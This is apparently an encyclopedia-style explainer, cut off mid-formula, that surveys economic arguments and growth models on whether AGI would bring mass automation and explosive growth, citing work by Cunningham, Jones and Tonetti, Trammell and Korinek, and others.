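# Would AGI Lead Directly to Mass Automation, Explosive Growth and Space Colonisation?

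## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do. OpenAI and several other companies say they aim to build it. In many accounts of the future, machines first take over most jobs, then the world economy starts to grow many times faster than it does now, and finally industry spreads into space. Economists, engineers and AI researchers disagree about almost every link in that sequence, and some of the doubters are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do.

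In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, using a robot for the physical ones, and concludes that its economic effects would have no precedent in human history. He expects his economist friends to find this obviously wrong and his AI friends to find it obviously right. Part of the disagreement arises because the claim that society would change beyond recognition soon after AGI arrives combines at least five steps, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

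### The steps between AGI and a changed society

The chain starts with capability, when a system that can do the work exists somewhere. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish this stage from deployment in widely used products, and both from measurable changes in productivity, labour markets or geopolitics. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because the two are predicting different things.

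Automation also depends on cost. A system that does a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's wage will replace few lawyers. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models this by treating the tasks AGI could technically take over as a ceiling, which actual use approaches gradually. Firms have a reason to speed up the switch once the machine costs no more than the worker. The number of copies matters as much as the price. Cunningham's thought experiment begins with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, roughly the number of advanced AI chips likely to exist in 2030 (in Nvidia H100 equivalents), and doubles that number every year. This assumes one chip per AGI. If each needed a thousand chips, the same hardware would supply 100,000 workers, about as many as one large company employs.

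Adoption is another separate matter. An insurer that wants AGI to settle claims must redesign its procedures, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects such obstacles to delay adoption no matter how capable the system is, and another that expects very capable systems to solve many of their own deployment problems, learning on the job as a new employee would.

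Physical production needs robots, factories, mines and power stations as well as intelligence. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, the AI risk forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that includes these physical needs, which she called a "self-sufficient AI population". It means AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. An AI able to run the whole production chain would still fall short of this milestone if people still built and repaired the power plants.

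The last step is society's consent. Voters, courts, unions and customers can refuse a use of AI even if it works. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that an AI cannot do a medical researcher's whole job, whatever its abilities, if nobody allows it to run large experiments on people. Society may also have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Work by Acemoglu and Lensman, summarised in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), shows that gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear all of them.

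The whole sequence is less likely than any single step in it. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of happening within ten years, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 percent. The steps are surely not independent, though, because an AGI that cut its own running costs and designed better robots would make several of them more likely at once. Much of the disagreement is about how much this would help.

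### Three readings of "follow directly"

The claim that AGI would lead directly to explosive growth or space settlement can mean that these would come soon afterwards, that they would need no further inventions, or that nobody could prevent them. People switch between these readings, though one could easily be true without the others.

Suppose AGI arrives without good robots and then designs them within three years. Automated factories would come soon after AGI, but they would depend on another major invention. Or suppose a government already has every tool it needs to automate its tax office but still takes twenty years to do it. Space settlement might be nearly certain in the very long run but still take centuries.

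Whether anyone could prevent the change is the most contested of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning how well it can solve the tasks people set it, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people decide how much power to grant a system, however capable it becomes. Cunningham answers that the incentive to dodge restrictions would grow with the potential gains. Both claims can be true, because people could be able to restrict AI and still have to give up large gains to keep doing so, especially if they are one country among many.

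For a person planning a career or a law, the useful version of the claim is demanding because it requires the change to come within years of AGI, with no further major invention or separate social decision in between.

### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

AGI has no agreed definition, so it is unclear what kind of system the question starts from. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces one definition back to 1997. It required systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's own definition covers only non-physical work, done at an expert level and including complex projects that last months. *A Definition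 of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the cognitive versatility of a well-educated person as its standard and leaves out motor skills. The paper states that its measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that can also act reliably in the physical world and solve unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable humans.

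Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these are different quantities, so more evidence about what a system can do will not by itself bring the definitions together. Some definitions also assume the answer. METR lists some that require $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 percent a year. If AGI means "AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year", then AGI brings fast growth by definition, and the dispute becomes whether AGI will ever arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar complaint about OpenAI's wording. They say that whether machines outperform people at most valuable work is a fact about the state of the world, which no laboratory test of a system could establish.

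The most important distinction is between AGI with and without capable robots. A cognitive-only AGI can do any work done at a computer but has no robots that can match humans at physical work. It could write software, draft contracts and plan a mine, but people would still have to dig the mine. It could lead fairly directly to mass automation of office work, but it would have to solve robotics before it could lead to industry that reproduces itself.

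The effects also depend on how many AGIs there are and how much they cost. A few thousand very expensive AGIs would probably work where an hour of thought is worth most, such as in research, and would affect the rest of the economy mainly through their discoveries. Hundreds of millions of cheap ones could compete for ordinary jobs straight away. Cunningham's conclusion is about plentiful AGI with robots, which is the most favourable case for the inference, and it doesn't necessarily hold in the other cases.

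### Growth rates and doubling times

Small differences in annual growth compound into very large differences in income. A quantity that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
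| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

The top row is roughly the American record: Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), puts US growth at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The economists Moll and Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), recommend starting from the last column, by first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Someone who expects incomes to double in that time expects growth of 4.7 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, even if it sounds modest. A rate of 16.6 percent means ten times the income after 15 years and a hundred times after 30. Growth would not jump overnight, so later years would have to exceed these rates to reach the same income.

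Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Even ordinary growth of 3.5 percent a year would make world output about 30 times larger in a century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that today's kinds of resources could support an economy that size.

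### What GDP leaves out

All these rates refer to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. The economist Anton Korinek acknowledges on the podcast Clearer Thinking that GDP misses many things people care about. AGI also poses a more technical problem. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by what people spend on it, so the faster a product's price falls, the less its abundance may count. Suppose digital services account for 5 percent of spending and double in a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. GDP then grows by about 6 percent. If digital services become so cheap that they account for only 1 percent of spending, the same doubling yields GDP growth of about 2 percent.

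AI output may already be growing much faster than GDP reflects. The newsletter Import AI quotes a paper with a preliminary estimate that US AI output was about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. Little of that growth is visible in GDP, partly because the price of each unit of AI work keeps falling. The growth figure depends heavily on the quality adjustment, so it is better evidence that quality-adjusted output and GDP can diverge than of how much better off people are.

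GDP can also stay steady during political or military upheaval. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which AI capabilities advance rapidly inside laboratories while the outside economy barely changes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes among its scenarios an extreme version held by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which growth stays near 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. So ordinary GDP figures would not prove that AGI had changed little. Hours worked, the number of robots, energy use and the mass launched into orbit are more direct signs of automation and physical expansion.

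### Tasks, weak links and substitution

Economists distinguish growth that comes from using more labour and capital from growth that comes from getting more out of each unit. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the second. If a country has 10 percent more workers and 10 percent more machines, and output rises by 12 percent, TFP has grown by about 2 percent. AGI could contribute to both kinds of growth, by adding labour and by doing research that finds better methods. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sorts the economic literature in a similar way, separating capital that can "self-replicate" from capital that can "self-improve". It also examines the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, which has stayed roughly constant in industrial countries for most of two centuries.

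Many models in this literature are task-based, meaning that they treat output as the product of many tasks, each done by people or machines. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

How much a faster task helps the whole depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Take a firm that puts up houses and has two equally important tasks, designing (*D*) and building (*B*). With an elasticity σ, its output is

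Y = (½ D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose both tasks start at 1, so output is 1, and AI then multiplies the design work by 100 while building stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes the square root of D × B, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it not quite doubles, and even infinite design work would only double it, because every house still needs builders. Building is then the weak link, an essential task that stays slow and limits total output. The firm can raise that limit by moving designers into building. If half its staff were designers and all of them became as good at building as the existing builders, output at σ = 0.5 would reach about 3.9.

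If the firm also has robots that multiply building by 100, output rises 100-fold whatever the elasticity. Cunningham therefore argues that a bottleneck in human labour shows only that AGI, as he defines it, has not yet arrived. The limits he does accept are land, energy and minerals.

### The main positions

Cunningham thinks that plentiful AGI with robots would soon make output roughly double every year. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, presents a model in which growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to, and thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036.

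Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate, but only slowly until machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, since double-digit growth would require five separate assumptions to all be true. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades and deny that AGI marks any threshold.

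Some of these people disagree less than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti describe an economy in which people still do some essential tasks, while Cunningham describes one in which machines can do all of them, so each account could be right about its own case. Cunningham's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is more fundamental, because they expect AI to spread slowly even after a system has passed whatever test of general ability people agree on.

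## Growth models in which AGI replaces all labour

Cunningham's expectation that output would double every year comes from ordinary growth theory. Economists developed that theory for a world in which investment produces more machines but not more people. If machines could do everything people do, the same equations would give much faster growth.

### Why growth needs people today

A common starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which relates output *Y* to capital *K* (machines, buildings and computers) and labour *L*:

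Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

*A* is total factor productivity. The exponents reflect the split of income in rich countries, where roughly a third goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Doubling both capital and the workforce doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent, because there are no new workers to run the extra machines.

Suppose people save a fraction *s* of output *Y*, and capital *K* wears out at a rate *d*. Capital then grows at a rate of *sY/K − d*. Each new machine adds less output than the one before, so *Y/K* falls as capital accumulates, and eventually all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines. From then on, the economy can grow only with more workers or better technology, and technology also depends on people, who do the research.

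Population once grew along with output. More food kept more people alive, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by the economist Michael Kremer that explains a million years of accelerating population growth in this way. This feedback loop broke around 1900, when birth rates fell even though incomes were rising. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI could restore it, because extra output could be used to build more computers, which would do the work that additional people once did. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable the oldest data are.

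### When investment can produce workers

Imagine a machine worker that costs *c* dollars and does the same work as a person. A firm can now spend its capital either on ordinary equipment or on machine workers. Once machine workers far outnumber people, the split that yields the most output is a third on equipment and two thirds on workers. Substituting these amounts into the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

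Y = A (K/3)^(1/3) (2K/3c)^(2/3) = B K

where B = 0.53 A / c^(2/3). The exponents on capital now add up to one, so doubling capital doubles output, however much capital there already is. Economists call this an AK model, after the letters they usually give the constant and capital. The economy grows at a rate of sB − d, and that rate no longer falls as capital accumulates.

Sustained growth can still be slow. With a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, an AK economy grows by 3 percent a year if a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, roughly the American figure today. If it yields two dollars, growth is 35 percent. Growth therefore depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker, since a lower *c* means a higher *B*. If technology keeps improving, *B* keeps rising and growth gets faster every year.

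Trammell and Korinek also calculate that, with these exponents, firms would start to build machine workers once each one costs less than twice the capital per human worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker, so the threshold would be around $850,000. The threshold rises as the country gets richer, so Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would eventually be profitable even if the price of the machines never fell, as long as somebody can build them at some price.

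The result doesn't require machines to be perfect substitutes for people. The two-task formula from the previous section shows this if capital and labour take the place of design and building, and labour is held fixed. With an elasticity of 2, output approaches a quarter of the capital stock as capital grows, so it is again proportional to capital. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can still at most double. According to Trammell and Korinek, the elasticity between capital and labour today is no higher than 1, and the question is whether AI would push it above 1. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result by separating work that is essential to growth from the rest. In his model, machines eventually take over all the essential work and output becomes proportional to computing power, even if people keep some of the other jobs.

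Land and minerals could bring back diminishing returns, since investment cannot produce more land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5 percent. If it stayed at 5 percent, the capital exponent could rise only to 0.95, and long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of TFP, compared with 1.5 times today. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then give output growth of 20 percent, which would be unprecedented but not explosive. But if machines cannot easily make up for scarce land or metals, the resource share will rise as machines multiply, and growth will slow.

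### A workforce that doubles every year

Cunningham places his 100 million AGIs, which double in number every year, in the United States, and writes in his draft that GDP would then rise by a third each year. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, growth eventually exceeds that, because output rises by 59 percent (a factor of 2^(2/3)) when labour doubles and capital stays the same. Growth is lower in the first years because the 165 million human workers do not double in number. The table shows both effects. In its last column, capital also grows, with the same 20 percent saving rate and 5 percent depreciation as before.

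| Year | AGIs (millions) | Human and AGI workers (millions) | Output growth, capital fixed | Output growth, capital growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 265 | – | – |
| 1 | 200 | 365 | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 400 | 565 | 34% | 37% |
| 3 | 800 | 965 | 43% | 48% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,365 | 54% | 65% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 102,565 | 59% | 93% |

Capital has to catch up before GDP doubles every year, which takes about a decade at ordinary saving rates, though growth passes 30 percent in the second year. Cunningham expects technological progress to speed up too. He argues that if the number of researchers grew by 100 percent a year instead of 5 percent, productivity growth would also rise 20-fold.

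These results all assume that an AGI is a perfect substitute for a human worker, meaning that it is as useful as an average person in whichever job is short of staff, including construction and hospital work. Cunningham's 100 million is a count of chips, and doubling the chips would not double the number of robot bodies, so the table overstates growth for an AGI that can do only cognitive work.

The example also assumes that the doubling can continue. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of Nvidia computing power has doubled about every ten months for six years, which is faster than the yearly doubling assumed here. But spending on all information processing equipment was under 2 percent of American GDP during that period. A much larger industry would have to compete with the rest of the economy for electricity and materials.

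Some objections do not apply to the example because it changes only the number of workers. Cunningham mentions the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks humans are already close to the limits of intelligence. Even if Chollet is right, billions of additional workers of ordinary ability would produce a great deal.

### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments that AI able to replace workers broadly would cause explosive growth. The one they find most convincing combines the AK model with research. Once a better design has been invented, a thousand factories can use it as easily as one. An economy that doubles its factories and machine workers therefore doubles its output, and if it also doubles its research, its technology improves too.

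How much better depends on the return to research, *r*. This is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises permanently by 1 percent. If α is the exponent on capital in production, with machine workers counted as capital, growth accelerates when

r + α > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy, taken from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find. With that estimate, the condition holds if α exceeds 0.68. Full automation would raise α to 1, or slightly less if land matters, which is well above that threshold.

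When it holds, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the date a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so a singularity in a model means that growth keeps accelerating until something the model leaves out stops it.

Their next argument needs no improvement in technology at all. If machine workers are cheap enough, investment can multiply them fast enough to make output grow by 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the highest cost per worker at which this happens:

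c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate *c* at $15,000, the price of enough hardware to match a human brain at 10^15 operations a second. The condition then requires a saving rate of about 20 percent, which Western countries have reached in the past. Delays in investment lower the predicted growth only a little.

The result is very sensitive to the cost per worker, though. At $30,000 the required saving rate is about 32 percent, and at $150,000 people would have to save everything they earn. Falling hardware prices would lower the cost, but nobody knows how much computing an AGI would need, and the $15,000 does not include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that machine workers wear out slowly. A chip that needs replacing every four years loses about a quarter of its value each year, and replacing such chips would use up much of the saving.

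Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, also argues that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a one-time burst of growth, even if people still had to do some of the work. If automation made output 14 times larger over ten years, growth would average about 30 percent a year, which would be explosive. Over forty years, the same increase would average only about 7 percent a year. Epoch AI thinks the transition from the first economically important AI to full automation could take less than forty years, but it is unsure how much more productive AI would be at the tasks it took over. Tasks that stay slow could also make the jump much smaller.

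Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. This estimate accounts for the possibility that sufficiently capable AI never arrives, so their estimate should be higher if AGI is built. They consider regulation one of the most serious objections, and warn that all the models extrapolate far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

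### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek ask what happens if AI automates only production or only research. If machines can make goods and more machines without human labour, growth rises dramatically even if research goes on as before. The AK model already produces this result.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. Suppose AI does all the research but people are still essential for making things. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which funds 1 percent more automated research, which improves technology by another *r* percent. If *r* is a third, the successive gains are 1 percent, 1/3 percent, 1/9 percent and so on, which add up to only 1.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that automating research would raise long-run productivity growth by half, from a third of the population growth rate to half of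 it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, productivity growth would rise from about 0.3 percent to 0.5 percent a year.

There could still be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The burst might also produce the robots needed to automate production, and after that the stronger result would apply. This case matters most for a cognitive-only AGI, which could take over much of research long before it could run a factory unaided.

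The return to research could also be higher for machines. As laboratories expand, they have to hire less able people, whereas a company can copy its best AI researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that *r* would be about 0.6 without this decline in researchers' ability. They also report much higher returns in the fields closest to AI, about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software. Neither figure accounts for help from other industries, so both may be too high. If *r* stayed above 1, automated research could cause explosive growth even while people still worked in production.

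On the other hand, research may need information that only the wider economy generates, such as how a new machine performs in daily use. Firms would also have less reason to pay for inventions if automated research made each one obsolete within weeks, because they expect to profit from an invention only until a better one replaces it.

### When feedback loops overcome diminishing returns

A research feedback loop in software can begin without new hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who can then look for further savings. Without such savings or new chips, the number of researchers stays fixed, and research gradually slows as ideas get harder to find.

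Software is only one of several fields that help one another. Better AI designs better chips, which run more AI, and both increase the income that pays for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth in such a network. Growth is explosive when two kinds of feedback loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns: technological loops, in which fields of research speed each other up, and economic loops, in which higher output pays for more research.

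Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition compactly. List everything that accumulates, such as software quality, chip quality and the number of chips. For each pair of items *i* and *j*, let M_ij be the percentage increase in the yearly additions to *i* when there is 1 percent more of *j*. These numbers form a matrix *M*, and growth accelerates by itself when

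ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(M) is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops.

In an invented example with two fields, software and chips, a 1 percent improvement in either field speeds up progress in that field by 0.6 percent and in the other by 0.5 percent. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1, but the two can together, because ρ(M) is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If each sped up the other by only 0.3 percent, ρ(M) would be 0.9 and progress would slow down.

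A little automation outside software can matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and it reached a singularity within six years. They also found that the result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, if automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure follows from assuming that software research is fully automated and that past returns to research continue, and the simulation is not evidence for either assumption.

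### How many researchers can work at once

Those returns come from a past in which the number of researchers grew fairly slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how far models extrapolate from them. It assumes effective research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches the human total, and that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by about 68 percent. Under these assumptions, technology advances as much in ten years as it otherwise would in more than 300. By the end there are nearly ten million times as many researchers as at the start, and the calculation still applies the same 68 percent to each further doubling.

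Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that invent the same thing achieve little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to test each improvement before building on it.

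He adds technology for doing research in parallel to the usual model. Examples include an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research speed then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology to use them in parallel. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard prediction still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

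AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, and he still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. But almost nobody has measured how quickly the limit on parallel work can rise. He suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents start to repeat one another's work.

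A hard limit on parallel research would weaken the case for growth through production less than the case for growth through research. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work and technology can never improve faster than some fixed rate. Output growth still keeps rising, because improving technology makes each generation of machines better at building the next.

### Computing power and experiments

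AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and experiments used the rest. A million new AI researchers sharing the same stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence on this mixed. Their central estimates of *r* are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, fully automated research would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Small experiments sometimes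 predict what will work at large scale, and AI might find ways to make them more reliable.

Some better algorithms are useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 at small scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, there might not be enough computing power to use new methods. Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more, although researchers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

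The economic loop could supply more chips, but it is slower because factories and power stations take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues assess how close the software loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests. They roughly estimate that for this to happen, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point since early 2025, based on staff reports that probably overstate it, but they think the gain is rising.

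Even a loop that passed this threshold might not speed up most of the economy for a while. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could become better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a hospital or a building site. Explosive progress in AI research would then not produce explosive growth in output.

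## Growth models in which some tasks stay slow

Machines that could do all the work would make very fast growth possible, but a few tasks that still needed people might hold back everything else. Many economists expect this to keep growth moderate for decades. Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed version of this argument, using seventy years of American data and simulations of the future.

### The gain from doing some tasks without limit

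Suppose machines could do a certain set of tasks in unlimited quantities, while the output of every other task stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti show that total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that those tasks account for now and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula comes from the same production function as the house-building example. Output there depends on a sum with one term for each task, and in competitive markets each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of GDP. When σ is below 1, a task's term shrinks as its output grows, so a task done without limit drops out. The sum then falls from 1 to 1 − s, and converting it back into output gives the formula.

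| Tasks done without limit | Share of GDP | Output at σ = 0.3 (today = 1) | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 1 or 2 percent if σ is 0.5 or less. Jones and Tonetti's case for cognitive work is the closest of the three to a cognitive-only AGI. They assume that half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, goes to jobs a remote worker could do. They put the gain at 18 percent when σ is 0.3, though the formula gives 19. Spread over ten years, a gain of 19 percent would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth.

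The results depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. Most of the estimates they cite are between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. But these studies describe past technology, and a machine that could learn almost any job might substitute for people more easily.

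The formula also assumes that displaced workers do nothing useful. If all the office workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, automating cognitive work would raise output by about 48 percent at σ = 0.3. The difference is much larger in the 95 percent case. If people did every task at the start and then all moved to the last 5 percent, each remaining task would have 20 times as many workers, and output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Over twenty years, that would be growth of 24 percent a year instead of 6.6 percent. Many accountants would make poor electricians or nurses, so the actual gain in output would probably fall between the estimates with and without reemployment.

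### Baumol's cost disease

Slow tasks tend to become a larger part of the economy over time. When other employers raise wages, a nursery has to raise its own or lose staff, even if each worker still looks after the same number of children. Childcare then becomes more expensive relative to machine-made goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

Products that improve quickly, by contrast, take up a shrinking share of the economy. *on not feeling the agi* gives the example of farming, which has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent as food has become cheaper. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid for the use of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1. If AI made office work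 almost free, its share of GDP would probably shrink too, and growth would depend more and more on whatever remained expensive.

In the 95 percent case, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest these might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

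However, slow sectors can speed up. In *The quiet revolution in services*, the economist Dani Rodrik reports that between 2000 and 2024, labour productivity grew by 3 percent a year in American restaurants and other food service and by 4.4 percent in wholesale trade, but by only 0.2 percent in manufacturing. Economists had long expected services to slow growth, so the tasks that improve slowly today may not be the ones that improve slowly in the future. But even 4.4 percent a year is far below what explosive growth would require.

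### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

How soon the slow tasks would matter depends on how quickly machines take over the rest. Official statistics cover output, wages and capital but not the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines did in various years, and averaged the answers.

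By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then estimate how fast machines and people have improved at their tasks. When people hand over some tasks, they can concentrate on the others, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. In private business, this effect accounts for all the growth that might otherwise be attributed to people improving, so the rest of productivity growth must come from machines, which have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost.

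These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and they plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. The choice of σ matters less, but the gap still ranges from 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 to 6.2 at σ = 0.5. The calculation also assumes that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti think this is plausible because tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are often easy for machines.

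### Two simulations of the future

Their simulations add a feedback loop in which part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more of the work in production and research.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Because automation is so slow, it makes almost no difference for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always require people.

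In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American rate, so the timing is better read as about forty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry than as a calendar date.

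Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test for whether growth will explode:

Φ ≈ (p + x / (1 − σ)) / g

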